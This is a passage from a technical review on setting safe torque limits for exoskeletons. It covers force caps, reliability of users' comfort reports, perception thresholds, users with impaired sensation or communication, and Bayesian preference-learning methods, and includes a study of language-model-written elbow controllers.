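Data from similar users can narrow the choice. Gurriet's software selected a gait according to the user's height, mass and leg dimensions. These measurements help fit the movement to the body, but they are a weaker guide to what the user will tolerate. A therapist who uses other users' records to choose a starting torque should start below the lowest torque that any of them found uncomfortable, rather than near the average. She should be free to go lower if the user is tired, anxious or in pain that day.

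Some learning methods don't begin from a safe starting point. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) started with random settings and used people's preferences and safety labels to tune a barrier filter on a four-legged robot. They considered occasional unsafe settings undesirable but not catastrophic, which is reasonable for a robot that isn't worn.

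### Controllers written by language models

*Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) shows what fixed caps can and can't do when software has wide freedom to choose the assistance. In the experiment, five language models wrote controllers for an elbow exoskeleton: two versions of GPT (6-astra and 6-sol), DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Each was given a description of the task and hardware, and its code turned the elbow's angle and speed into a torque. Separate software capped the torque on each arm at 9 N·m and its rate of change at 55 N·m per second. If this software detected a fault, such as a late calculation or an elbow angle out of range, it stopped using the model's code and tried to set the torque to zero.

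The only participant was a healthy 20-year-old man. He did three curls with a 2 kg dumbbell, lifted a 2 kg box onto a table, and carried a 17.5 kg bag of water for two steps. After each trial, the model received his comments, his muscle activity and whether he had completed the task. It could then revise its code or keep it for the next trial.

He could not complete the curls with the first controllers from DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, because the exoskeleton interfered when he tried to lower his arm. The first 6-astra controller let him finish and reduced biceps activity by 33%, but the assistance felt abrupt and too strong, and lowering the arm was difficult. He found only 6-sol's first controller satisfactory. He completed the box lift with all five, though several felt abrupt or jerky. In the water-bag task, the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi controllers began assisting before he had grasped the bag,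 and Kimi's prevented him from completing the task.

After one round of feedback, he completed every task with every model. He was still highly dissatisfied with the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi controllers for the curls and the water bag, even though all three reduced activity in both biceps during the water-bag task. Software that measured success by biceps activity alone would not have detected his dissatisfaction.

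The team then tested the revised 6-astra controllers in unexpected situations. When the participant dropped the bag early, the assistance continued, and all four recorded muscles worked harder over the trial than in the normal task. The assistance probably continued because the controller couldn't measure the load in his hands and had to infer it from his elbow movements. The rate cap can't explain it, because it would have allowed even 9 N·m to fall to zero in 0.16 seconds.

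The experiment had only one participant, so it is too small to rank the models. It does show that a controller can stay within a force limit and still block a movement or push at the wrong time. Force caps therefore do not ensure comfort or suitable timing. Timing needs its own checks, such as a rule that removes assistance when the load disappears, and designers should test these checks without a wearer first. A blocked movement or mistimed push is also more dangerous at the hip than at the arm, because it could trip someone.

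### What tight caps cost

Very low caps would prevent some of these problems, but they may also exclude helpful settings. Cosner and colleagues warn that a system becomes extremely conservative when each part allows for its own worst case. If the therapist wanted to keep the highest pressure on the hypothetical user's thigh below 10 kPa instead of 16, the torque could not exceed about 9.5 N·m, even with a loose strap. No tuning method could then find a setting of 13 N·m with a later peak, even if that would suit her best.

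A tight cap can also limit help in an emergency. In *Efficacy of stumble recovery assistance in a knee exoskeleton*, a pilot study with simulated walking impairments, the exoskeleton gave a burst of torque when it detected a stumble. The researchers thought a device with more torque and speed would have helped more. Designers could allow a higher cap for such bursts, but a false alarm would then push a user walking normally. In the hazard survey, about half of respondents named incorrect reactions to body movements as a cause of unintended motion.

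Better contact with the body can reduce this drawback. If the hypothetical user's cuff pressed on 160 cm² instead of 80, the mean pressure at 16 N·m would fall from 8 to 4 kPa. In *i-Socket* (2026), a customized prosthetic socket lowered one user's peak pressure over the shin bone from 73 to 40 kPa. A clinician can reasonably raise a cap between sessions after measuring such an improvement, but the tuning software should never raise it by itself.

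How low the cap should be depends mainly on what the user can feel. The hypothetical user's cap only has to rule out torques that could injure her, because the robot can use her answers to find a lower personal limit. For someone with no feeling in the legs, the cap has to be low enough to be safe without any feedback, even if that prevents some useful assistance.

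## How well users can report discomfort

A system has to rely on the user's answers to find a personal limit below the fixed cap. People return fairly reliably to a setting they like, but they rate comfort much less consistently, and comfort is closer to what a safety limit depends on.

### Scales, labels and body maps

A visual analogue scale is a line, usually 100 mm long, with opposite statements at its ends, such as "very uncomfortable" and "very comfortable". The user marks a point between them. A mark read to the nearest millimetre could carry more than six bits of information, compared with at most two for a label from four categories.

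In practice, most of that precision is noise. In *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort* (El Husaini, Maberry and Martin, 2023), 14 healthy young adults walked in ankle exoskeletons for three minutes at each of about ten settings, then repeated them. After each walk, they rated their comfort on a tablet that also showed their previous mark. The repeatability coefficient was 39 mm, meaning that two ratings of the same setting should fall within 39 mm of each other 95% of the time. A typical participant's marks for all the settings spanned only 40 mm, so two ratings of one setting could differ by about as much as the ratings of the best and worst settings. For pain ratings on such a scale, the coefficient is 12 to 20 mm.

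Averaging several ratings would reduce the error. If the errors are independent, the coefficient for the average of n ratings is 39/√n mm, so reducing it to 16 mm takes six ratings. At three minutes each, that is 18 minutes of walking for a single setting.

Participants also hardly separated comfort from usefulness. Their answers about comfort had a correlation of 0.79 with their answers to a second question, about how helpful the exoskeleton was as the toes left the ground. Someone who likes the push may therefore underreport discomfort from a strap that rubs.

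Ordinal labels take only a few seconds and don't imply more precision than the user has, but they are noisy too. A coefficient of 39 mm implies that a single rating has a standard deviation of about 14 mm (39 ÷ 2.77). If the same noise applied to four categories of 25 mm each, a user would correctly label a setting in the middle of a category a little under two thirds of the time, and a setting on a boundary half the time. The safety limit lies on the boundary between "very bad" and "bad".

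A body map lets the user mark where the discomfort is. Garcia, Arauz and colleagues (2023) used a list of six body areas for the same purpose in *Impact of a passive upper-body exoskeleton on muscle activity*. Thirty healthy adults rated their discomfort in each area from 0 to 10 before and after carrying a 15 kg box back and forth for ten minutes. Locating discomfort takes longer than giving one overall rating, but it helps a therapist decide what to change. For example, soreness under the thigh strap calls for a different correction from an ache in the knee. Collecting ratings beforehand also keeps the therapist from blaming the device for soreness the user already had. The experiment did not test whether people would report discomfort in the same places after an identical session.

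### Whether comparisons are more reliable than scores

Researchers often justify asking for comparisons by saying that people compare more reliably than they score. Li and colleagues make this claim for the Atalante exoskeleton, but they cite earlier work and did not test it themselves. They made labels noisier than preferences in their simulations because they expected labels to be noisier.

El Husaini's experiment is a more direct test, because each new mark also showed whether the participant found the setting better than the previous one, worse or the same. Turning scores into comparisons did not make these answers reliable. When the same pair of settings was repeated, only 48% of the rankings matched, whereas guessing would have matched about a third. In 26 of 125 cases, participants reversed their preference between the two settings.

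Other experiments are more encouraging. The prosthesis users Shepherd and Rouse tested were consistent about whether they wanted the ankle stiffer or softer. In *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, seven people with below-knee amputations answered the same kind of question about ankle angle. When the ankle was 1.5° from the angle they preferred, 84% of their answers would have moved it closer to that angle.

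These results may differ for reasons other than the form of the question. El Husaini and colleagues point out that people in some preference experiments took only a few steps before answering, whereas their own participants walked for three minutes. Some of those participants noticed a difference at first but could no longer feel it by the end. Small differences between settings may also have made the task harder. Finally, people may base their preferences mainly on stability or effort, and could then be sure which setting they prefer but unsure which is more comfortable.

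Switching quickly between clearly different settings therefore seems at least as important as asking for a comparison. To settle this, researchers would have to ask the same people for both scores and side-by-side choices after exposures of equal length.

The order of the settings may also matter. In a pilot with two men, El Husaini and Martin (2022), in *Repeatability of a Visual Analogue Scale to Measure Comfort of an Exoskeleton*, tested eight levels of ankle stiffness, expecting moderate levels to be the most comfortable. The ratings clearly showed that pattern in three of the four sessions in which stiffness rose step by step, but did not reliably show it in sessions with a random order. This is mildly encouraging for a therapist who plans to raise torque in steps, but the stiffest setting always came last in a rising series, so tiredness could have produced part of the pattern.

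### Dials and stop buttons

Letting users adjust the device themselves gives more information per minute than the other methods, because the user searches the whole range and settles on a specific value. In a study by Ingraham and colleagues, 24 non-disabled people took an average of 105 seconds per trial to tune the size and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's peak torque. Across repeated trials, a person's choices had an average standard deviation of 1.7 N·m for size and 1.5% of a stride for timing.

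That is good repeatability for finding a person's preferred torque, since preferences ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 N·m across people, but it is less reassuring for setting a limit. By the same calculation as for the comfort scale, two choices by one person could differ by up to 4.7 N·m (2.77 × 1.7), more than half the torque that the hypothetical hip exoskeleton user has been rating as neutral.

Prosthesis users were less consistent with a dial than with stiffer-or-softer questions. Choices varied by 14.2% in the dial experiment by Shepherd and colleagues, compared with 5.6% when Shepherd and Rouse asked users whether they wanted the setting stiffer or softer. The two groups were small and had different amounts of practice, so the form of the question may not explain all of the difference. The questions also took more work, since each user answered more than 50 of them, at about 30 seconds per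 walk.

To find a safety limit with a dial, a user must always start low and turn the dial up until she wants no more. Designers should keep the dial's range below the outer limit and make the torque respond slowly to it.

A stop button takes almost no effort to use, and pressing it while the torque slowly rises marks a limit directly. However, the torque keeps rising while the user reacts. If it grows by 0.5 N·m per second and she takes one second to press the button, the recorded limit is 0.5 N·m too high, and the software should subtract that amount. If she does not press it, she may be comfortable, but she may also be distracted or determined to finish.

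### The smallest change a user can feel

If a user cannot feel the difference between two settings, her comparison of them is a guess. *Actuation Timing Perception of a Powered Ankle Exoskeleton* (Peng, Acosta-Sojo et al., 2022) measured the just-noticeable difference in timing. In three quarters of the trials, participants walked five strides with the exoskeleton's push starting at 26% of the stride and five with it starting earlier or later, in either order. In the remaining quarter, called catch trials, the two timings were identical. After each trial, participants said whether the timings were equal or different, and they answered "different" in 34% of the catch trials.

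The researchers allowed for such false alarms by fitting the curve

P("different") = α + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where x is the size of the shift, α is the false-alarm rate, k is the steepness of the curve and m is the just-noticeable difference. At x = m, the probability is halfway between α and 1, or 67% when α is 34%. A "reliably detectable" change is therefore one that people call different two times out of three, when they would say so one time in three anyway.

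The energy used in walking is much harder to feel. In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (2022), Medrano, Thomas and Rouse changed the assistance every two minutes and had participants show with a thumb up or down whether they were exerting themselves more than before. Most gave 100 answers over three four-hour sessions, although about 300 are usually recommended for such experiments.

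The table also includes two more studies. In *Design of a Powered Ankle Exoskeleton Controller*, Miller (2026) moved the torque peak earlier or later. In *Just noticeable differences for elbow joint torque feedback*, Kim and Asbeck (2021) masked touch and pressure so that people had to sense torque through their muscles and tendons.

| What changed | People tested | Just-noticeable difference | Variation |
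|---|---|---|---|
| Start of ankle torque (Peng and colleagues) | 14 healthy | 2.8% of a stride | Standard deviation of 0.6% of a stride between people |
| Peak of ankle torque (Miller) | 12 | 4.1% of a stride | About fourfold between people |
| Energy used in walking (Medrano and colleagues) | 10 healthy | 22.7% | 6.4 to 69.9% between people |
| Stiffness of a prosthetic ankle (Shepherd and colleagues) | 8 with below-knee amputations | 7.7% | 3.7 to 13.6% between people |
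| Torque on a still elbow (Kim and Asbeck) | 14 | 0.10 N·m | 0.20 N·m when the elbow already carried a load |

According to Medrano and colleagues, exoskeletons over the past decade have reduced the energy used in walking by an average of 9.6%. An average user would have a 61% chance of noticing a reduction that size, compared with 50% by guessing. Yet people adjust their gait to save as little as 5%. They apparently respond to differences they cannot describe, so their answers leave out some of what their bodies sense.

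Ingraham's participants returned to their preferred timing more precisely than either timing threshold would suggest. They could move the control back and forth, which may have made small shifts easier to feel. A given shift also changed the ankle's movement about three times as much in some of Peng's participants as in others, so one threshold will not suit everyone. Users will often guess when software asks them to choose between two timings less than about 3% of a stride apart.

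Step size is harder to choose for hip torque because there appears to be no published just-noticeable difference for it. The elbow result suggests that people could feel a small fraction of a newton-metre, but those participants were holding an arm still and concentrating on it. Sensitivity to squeezing suggests a much coarser limit. In *The CUFF, Clenching Upper-limb Force Feedback wearable device* (2023), people wearing an arm band that tightens needed a change of 2.21 N, or about 25%, to notice a difference from 9 N. If the same percentage applied to the hypothetical user's thigh strap, she would need a change of 2 N·m to notice a difference from 8 N·m.

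The therapist can raise the torque by 1 N·m at a time and ask the user to compare levels two steps apart, such as 7 and 9 N·m. The therapist should not take bigger steps just to get clearer answers, since a bigger step could take the user further past her limit. Feeling no difference between 8 and 9 N·m is not evidence that 9 N·m is safe.

Very small changes carry a different risk. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may be less sensitive to a series of small changes than to one abrupt change. If software raised the torque by 2% per stride, the torque would double in 35 strides, and the user would not be likely to notice any single increase. Capping the total increase per session and regularly returning to an earlier setting would guard against this.

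### Why answers go wrong

Peng and colleagues doubt that people remember timings well enough to reliably compare ones experienced tens of minutes apart. El Husaini's participants ranked inconsistently even when shown their previous mark. Order also matters, since the healthy participants in an earlier gait-pattern study tended to prefer whichever pattern came last. Presenting each pair in both orders reveals this bias but doubles the number of exposures.

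Getting used to a device is harder to allow for. In El Husaini's experiment, 11 of the 14 participants had a clearly different pattern of comfort the second time, and for six of them the most comfortable settings had become more moderate. Their rankings of neighbouring settings also changed, which suggests that they weren't just using the scale differently. El Husaini and colleagues think that people may have adapted within each three-minute walk. A strap still puts the same load on the skin after a user stops noticing it, so her later answer shouldn't simply replace the earlier one.

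Later answers are still necessary, because an early one can reveal an abrupt push or a pinch but not discomfort that develops slowly.

Fatigue did not steadily lower the ratings over 20 short walks, but the participants were healthy and in their early twenties. Someone with weak hips could tire much sooner, and might then find a previously comfortable torque unpleasant or say everything is fine so they can sit down.

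Users may also answer a different question than the one asked. Some people in Peng's study took "preferred timing" to mean the timing they noticed least, while others wanted to feel the device helping. Medrano and colleagues varied three features of the torque at once so that participants could not judge exertion just by how strong the push felt. For discomfort, the most likely confusion is between fear and pain. A frightened user may need a handrail or more practice, while a user in pain may need a looser strap or less torque. Both are good reasons to end the exposure, but treating fear as pain could set a permanent limit that practice would have made unnecessary.

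Some users say what they think the clinician wants to hear. Shepherd and colleagues excluded one of their eight participants from part of the analysis because of acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree regardless of the question. Fear of losing the device could have a similar effect. Someone who has waited months for an exoskeleton, or who needs to tolerate it to stay in a trial, has a strong reason not to mention a sore thigh. Both motives lead to under-reporting (not reporting discomfort or harm), which makes the estimated limit too high.

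### Users who cannot feel or cannot say

A complete spinal cord injury usually leaves little or no feeling in the legs, but many people have incomplete injuries and patchy sensation. Clinicians map sensation by testing light touch and pinprick at 28 points on each side of the body and scoring each point as absent, altered or normal. A therapist can use the map to judge where to trust a user's answers. For example, if a user has normal sensation at the waist and none at the thigh, a report that nothing hurts is useful only for checking the waist belt.

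Roughly half of people with diabetes eventually develop nerve damage, and up to half of those cases cause no symptoms, so asking people whether their feet feel numb is not enough. A quick check is to press the sole with a nylon thread that bends at 10 grams of force. Someone who cannot feel it has lost the sensation that would normally warn of an injury.

Stroke can affect both feeling and communication. Estimates vary with the test, but around half of stroke patients lose some sense of touch or position, and about a third have aphasia, a loss of language, in the early weeks. People with aphasia may say yes when they mean no. A therapist can check for this by asking questions with known answers, then use pictures or pointing if speech proves unreliable. People with neglect fail to attend to one side, usually the left, and may sincerely report no problem with a left leg that the device is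 hurting. Asking about each leg separately while touching it may help, but a "no" about the neglected side is weak evidence that nothing hurts.

From about age four or five, children can usually point to a drawn face that matches their pain. Younger children tend to choose the faces at either end of the scale, and many children try to give the answer an adult seems to want. A parent may recognise distress sooner than a therapist, so either should be able to stop the device. Adult limits are a poor starting point for children, whose bodies are smaller and still growing.

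### What sensors and observers can add

Pressure sensors are the best substitute for self-reports where a user has no feeling, because they measure something close to the cause of injury. But they don't measure how much pressure a particular person's tissue can bear. In Nam's cuff experiment, people differed widely in how much oxygen their muscles lost at the same pressure.

Skin checks show the effect of the load only after the exposure. Redness that doesn't briefly turn pale when pressed, or that is still there half an hour later, is a reason to lower the load or refit the cuff. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where warmth, swelling or firmness may be better signs. The muscle underneath can be damaged even if the thigh looks normal.

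Muscle activity is a poor stand-in for comfort. In Garcia's carrying task, the exoskeleton reduced discomfort, heart rate and peak muscle activity in the lower back, but median activity on the right side of the back rose from 76% to 101% of its level in a reference exercise. Software would therefore have shown an improvement or a worsening depending on whether it tracked the peaks or the median. Garcia and colleagues did not set out to test whether any of these signals could replace a person's report.

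Heart rate rises with exertion, excitement and fear as well as pain, and some heart medicines and high spinal cord injuries reduce this rise. Skin conductance, which depends on sweating, also rises when someone walks hard, and people with spinal cord injuries may sweat abnormally below the injury. A camera can detect a grimace, but people also grimace with effort, and a stroke can weaken one side of the face. There is little evidence on how accurately any of these signals detects discomfort in someone walking in an exoskeleton.

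A user who stiffens, shortens her steps or stops pushing may be protecting something that hurts, but she may equally be tired or bored. An exoskeleton can often detect these changes from joint angles and forces. They are good reasons to reduce the torque and ask her about discomfort. Sensor signals should only ever make the system more cautious, because letting a calm heart rate overrule a complaint would make the device more dangerous.

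### How to ask

The following procedure suits a user who can feel and speak normally, such as the hypothetical woman whose torque is rising from 6 N·m. It draws on the experiments above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before the first exposure, the therapist records any existing soreness, area by area. She explains that a complaint will not cost the user the device, and that some "new" settings will be repeats.
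2. The user first compares two clearly different settings no stronger than the safe seed, such as 4 and 6 N·m, to learn what a change feels like.
3. About 20 seconds into each exposure, and again after two minutes, the therapist asks the same questions in the same words: "Is anything pressing, rubbing or hurting? Where?" and then "Do you feel unsteady or unsafe?" She avoids "Is that all right?", which invites a yes.
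4. At the end of the exposure, the user chooses one of the four labels on a keypad or card that the therapist cannot see, much as Shepherd and Rouse's users pointed to an arrow hidden from the prosthetists. The software records the label and lowers the torque if it is "very bad".
5. About one exposure in four is a catch trial that repeats a setting she has already accepted. If she often reports a change when there was none, her comparisons deserve less weight. A single session contains too few catch trials to measure this well, so the software should pool them over several sessions.
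6. She repeats the highest accepted setting at the end of the session and again on another day. If the answers disagree, the worse one counts until there is more evidence.
7. The therapist checks the skin under the cuffs after removing the device, and asks about pain again the next day.

Catch trials should never be a reason to ignore a complaint. If the user says that an unchanged torque has started to hurt, the strap may have slipped or the skin may have become sore. Ignoring the complaint could lead to an injury, which is worse than losing a few minutes to an unnecessary reduction.

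If a user cannot feel the cuffs, the therapist can still ask about steadiness, and can also ask about headache, sweating and dizziness, which may signal a dangerous change in blood pressure. The limit then has to be based on measured loads and skin checks, regardless of the comfort labels.

Any user can bring the device to its safe state with one press, word or agreed gesture, and nobody asks for a reason before it gets there. The user may explain afterwards, but if she doesn't, the therapist records the setting as over the limit for that day and does not try to persuade her to use it again. People who expect to have to justify a stop are likely to wait until they are sure something is wrong, and by then the load may already have done harm.

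## Estimating a user's limit from few answers

Even a therapist who asks carefully gets only a few noisy answers, and must estimate from them what the user would say about torques she has never felt. The usual method is Bayesian. It starts with a range of possible users, calculates how likely each would be to give the answers received, and assigns more probability to those who would be more likely to give them.

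### The model step by step

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to exoskeletons with CoSpar, an algorithm that learns from comparisons. *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices* (Tucker, 2023) later combined comparisons and labels in one model. Each setting x again has a hidden score f(x), here called its utility.

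The prior says what f might look like before the user has answered anything. CoSpar uses a Gaussian process with an average of zero, in which similar settings have similar utilities:

covariance of f(x) and f(x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here s is how widely utilities vary, and ℓ, the length scale, is how far an answer carries over to other settings. In CoSpar's tests on step length, ℓ was 3 cm, so the utilities of two step lengths 3 cm apart had a correlation of 0.61, and those at opposite ends of the 10 cm range were almost uncorrelated. The length scale matters for safety because, when it is long, an answer of "good" at 8 N·m also counts as evidence about 14 N·m.

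A likelihood says how probable an answer would be if f were known. For a pairwise preference it is

P(user prefers A to B) = ψ( (f(A) − f(B)) / c ), with ψ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where c is the noise in the user's comparisons. CoSpar used the normal curve for ψ, as Liu's formula did. Tucker found that the logistic curve shown here works better because it has heavier tails, which means that one odd answer distorts the model less.

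For an ordinal label, the model cuts the utility scale into categories at thresholds b₁, b₂ and b₃. The probability that setting x gets label number k is

P(label k) = ψ( (bₖ − f(x)) / d ) − ψ( (bₖ₋₁ − f(x)) / d ),

where d is the noise in the labels, b₀ is minus infinity and b₄ is plus infinity. Suppose the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, the noise is 0.5, and a setting has a utility of −0.5, in the middle of "bad". The user will call it "very bad" 27% of the time, "bad" 46%, "neutral" 22% and "good" 5%. Tucker sets the noise higher for labels than for comparisons, although the evidence for this is mixed.

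The posterior combines all of this:

P(f given the answers) ∝ P(f) × the likelihood of every comparison × the likelihood of every label.

This has no exact solution, so the software uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable f and fits a normal distribution around it. The result is the curve with a shaded band described in the first section. The band is symmetric, so it only roughly fits a user who has only said "fine", because her answers constrain how low her limit could be much more than how high.

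### Why a limit needs at least one label

As in Liu's formula, a comparison depends only on the difference between two utilities, so even a thousand comparisons would rank the settings without locating the user's limit. The software still prints a utility for each setting, but their overall level comes from the prior's mean of zero, which is a convention.

A label compares f(x) with a fixed threshold, so it does depend on the level. Pressing the stop button counts as a "very bad" label for the torque at that moment. Once a label has fixed the level at one setting, comparisons also help estimate the limit. If the hypothetical user labels 10 N·m "bad" and prefers it to 11 N·m, then 11 N·m is probably bad or worse, and she doesn't need to label it.

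### The hypothetical user's limit

A simpler version of the model, with one unknown number and two labels, is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that the hypothetical user's limit is equally likely to be 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 N·m, and that

P(she reports discomfort at torque x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − limit))).

At the limit, she reports discomfort half the time. Reducing that chance to 5% requires about 3 N·m less torque, so the limit in this formula is too high to use as the robot's torque setting.

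She walks at 8 N·m and then at 10 N·m, and says "fine" both times. For each possible limit, the table gives the product of the chances of those two answers. The products add up to 3.342, and dividing each one by that sum gives that limit's probability. The last column repeats the calculation for a user who reports only 70% of her discomfort.

| Limit (N·m) | "Fine" at 8 | "Fine" at 10 | Product | Probability | Discomfort at 12 | Probability if she reports 70% |
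|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.132 | 0.881 | 0.160 |
| 12 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.865 | 0.259 | 0.500 | 0.242 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.293 | 0.119 | 0.264 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.298 | 0.018 | 0.267 |

The chance of discomfort at 12 N·m is the average of the "discomfort at 12" column, weighted by probability:

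0.018 × 0.982 + 0.132 × 0.881 + 0.259 × 0.500 + 0.293 × 0.119 + 0.298 × 0.018 ≈ 0.30.

Two good answers have nearly ruled out a limit of 8 N·m but barely distinguish between 12, 14 and 16. There is still a 12% chance that she would report discomfort at 10 N·m if she tried it again. A second "fine" at 10 N·m would lower the risk at 12 N·m only from 30% to 24%. A complaint would be much more informative, but the therapist is trying to avoid one. If she tried 12 N·m and reported discomfort, the probability that her limit is 10 or 12 N·m would rise from 39% to 81%.

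Now suppose that she feels discomfort as the formula says but mentions it only 70% of the time. The chance of hearing "fine" becomes

P("fine" at x) = 1 − 0.7 × P(discomfort at x).

If her limit is 8, the chance of "fine" at 10 N·m rises from 0.119 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.881 = 0.383, and at 8 N·m from 0.5 to 0.65. The product for that limit is then 0.249 instead of 0.060. Repeating this for the other limits gives products that add up to 3.734 and the probabilities in the last column. The true chance of discomfort at 12 N·m is now

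0.067 × 0.982 + 0.160 × 0.881 + 0.242 × 0.500 + 0.264 × 0.119 + 0.267 × 0.018 ≈ 0.36.

The therapist would hear about it only 70% of the times it happened, or in about 25% of all cases. Under-reporting therefore raises the risk from 30% to 36% but lowers the chance of a complaint from 30% to 25%, so a therapist who relies on complaints would think this user safer than one who always reports.

The calculation assumes that she stays silent about discomfort at random. If silence is a habit, so that 70% of users always report discomfort and 30% never do, the risk at 12 N·m is 38%, and further "fine" answers reduce it more slowly. Nobody knows the right percentage for a particular user, and it is hard to estimate from her answers alone, because a user who tolerates the force and one who hides discomfort both say "fine". Skin checks and pressure readings can help to tell them apart.

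### What CoSpar and LineCoSpar found

CoSpar's main experiment had three able-bodied people walk in Atalante with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. Each person did 20 trials, ending each when ready to judge it, and said whether it was better or worse than the one before. They could also ask for a longer or shorter step. After five trials, the model had narrowed the preferred step length to a fairly small range. At the end, each person blindly ranked the gaits with the highest, middling and lowest predicted utility, and all three people's rankings matched the model's. Guessing would produce this result once in 216 times, though gaits so far apart should be easy to rank. One participant repeated the procedure with two pairs of parameters, with similar success.

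CoSpar becomes too slow with more parameters because it keeps a utility for every combination of their values, and six parameters with ten values each have a million combinations. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues solved this with LineCoSpar in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020). In each round, LineCoSpar draws a line in a random direction through the best setting found so far and updates the model only for points on that line and settings that already have feedback.

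Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton tuned six gait parameters in 30 trials, which took about an hour. The experimenters then compared each person's predicted best gait with four random ones, without telling the participants. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. The total of 20 out of 24 is good for so few answers, but the method clearly failed for the last person, and nothing in the first 30 trials seems to have indicated that it would.

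Neither experiment was designed to find a limit. Both algorithms also treat a suggestion as a preference, so a request for a longer step counts as evidence that the longer step is better, even though the user has not tried it. Tucker points out that someone may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. That mistake does little harm in a search for a favourite gait, but in a search for a torque limit, a request for more torque should never count as evidence that more is acceptable.

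### Answers from other users

*Exo-plore* (2026) proposes tuning exoskeletons in simulation. It notes that trials with people often allow fewer than 30 updates to the settings, and that people with impaired mobility often tolerate the process poorly. Building the prior from earlier users' limits can reduce the number of answers needed from a new user. If most earlier users had limits around 14 N·m, the prior can treat 16 N·m as more likely than 8 N·m.

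Suppose a clinic has records of 100 users: 1 had a limit of 8 N·m, 4 had a limit of 10, 25 had 12, 35 had 14 and 35 had 16. The table shows how using these records would affect the estimates for two users. The first says "fine" at 8 and 10 N·m. The second says "fine" at 8 but reports discomfort at 10. The mixed prior is the average of the equal prior and the distribution of limits in the clinic's records.

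| Prior | First user: discomfort at 12 N·m | Second user: discomfort at 10 N·m again |
|---|---|---|
| All five limits equally likely | 30% | 61% |
| Clinic records | 19% | 28% |
| Mixed | 23% | 54% |

The records of 100 earlier users make the next step look safer for the first user, as they should. But they also lead the estimator to treat the second user's complaint as noise, because hardly anyone before her had such a low limit. The mixed prior keeps a good part of the benefit for the first user and most of the protection for the second. It would be safer still to use other people's records to lower a starting torque but never to override a complaint.

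LineCoSpar's data include a real case of this. Tucker and Cheng's team fitted a formula for gait preference to five participants' answers and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each participant. The formula correctly predicted 62.5 to 100% of the answers for five participants but only 37.5% for the other, which is worse than chance. Most of the group preferred gaits in which the body falls forward into each step, but this person preferred to keep the body's weight over the feet. Height and weight would not have predicted the difference, since this person was within 1 cm and 5 kg of another participant.

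Atalante's software normally uses standard body data to estimate how a user's weight is distributed. According to Tucker, those data fit people with paraplegia poorly, so the experimenters added a parameter to correct the centre of mass for them. A clinic's records will also fit them poorly if most of the users in those records were healthy volunteers.

A prior can also be wrong for a new user because the people it was built from had more experience. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) cites work in which records from experienced wearers sped up tuning for new ones. Such records help find a good setting, but experienced wearers tend to want more assistance and tolerate more force, so a limit estimated from their records would probably be too high for a beginner.

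### The same user's answers in other conditions

Baek and colleagues' own method reuses one person's answers from other conditions, such as a different walking speed, and uses no data from other people. It multiplies the covariance between two observations by a second factor that shrinks as the conditions become less alike, so an answer at 1.0 m/s affects the estimate at 1.25 m/s considerably and the estimate at 1.5 m/s less.

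Nine healthy adults took part. Six used an ankle exoskeleton and six used an elbow exoskeleton, including three who used both. Each person in the ankle group tried 101 torque profiles at each of three speeds. The researchers then gave the model only five consecutive exposures per condition and checked how well its predictions matched those of a model built from all the data. Sharing answers between conditions raised the correlation from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Without sharing, the model would have needed about eight exposures per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to do as well.

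Sharing gave worse results in simulations where preferences changed abruptly from one condition to the next, and slightly worse results for the elbow with 20 exposures. The evidence is also entirely retrospective. The researchers chose the settings without regard to the answers, and nobody has yet used the method to choose what a wearer tries next.

The method would also need changes before it could find a limit. Participants called each setting acceptable, ambiguous or unacceptable, but the model converts these labels into comparisons, which discards the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Two unacceptable settings produce no comparison. If someone preferred a setting they had rated lower, the experimenters asked them to repeat their answers until the conflict disappeared. In a safety test, this could lead a user to withdraw a complaint. For the hypothetical user, discomfort at a slow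 walk could reasonably lower the limit at a faster one, but it would be much less reasonable to raise her limit for when she is tired because she was comfortable when rested.

### Combining preference with measurements

A user's answers can also be combined with measurements of how she walks. Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, studied nine people who had walking impairments after a stroke. Their device helps the foot push off by electrically stimulating the calf muscle, and has no motor. The researchers varied when the stimulation started and how strong it was. Each person walked for 30 seconds with each of 25 settings, and compared consecutive settings by saying which felt safer, which was more comfortable and which helped more. Thirty-six clinicians answered the same questions from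 videos.

Preferred settings and mechanically good settings often conflicted. The settings that best suited patients' preferences reduced the foot's forward push by a median of 0.030 newton-seconds per kilogram, while the settings that were best for push-off increased it by 0.068 but scored below average on preference. The clinicians' ratings could not resolve this conflict because their judgments of safety, comfort and help were strongly correlated, as might be expected when people judge from video.

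The researchers' compromise is to maximize preference minus a penalty:

score(a) = P(a) + α · Σⱼ (|wⱼ| / σⱼ) · min(Mⱼ(a), 0).

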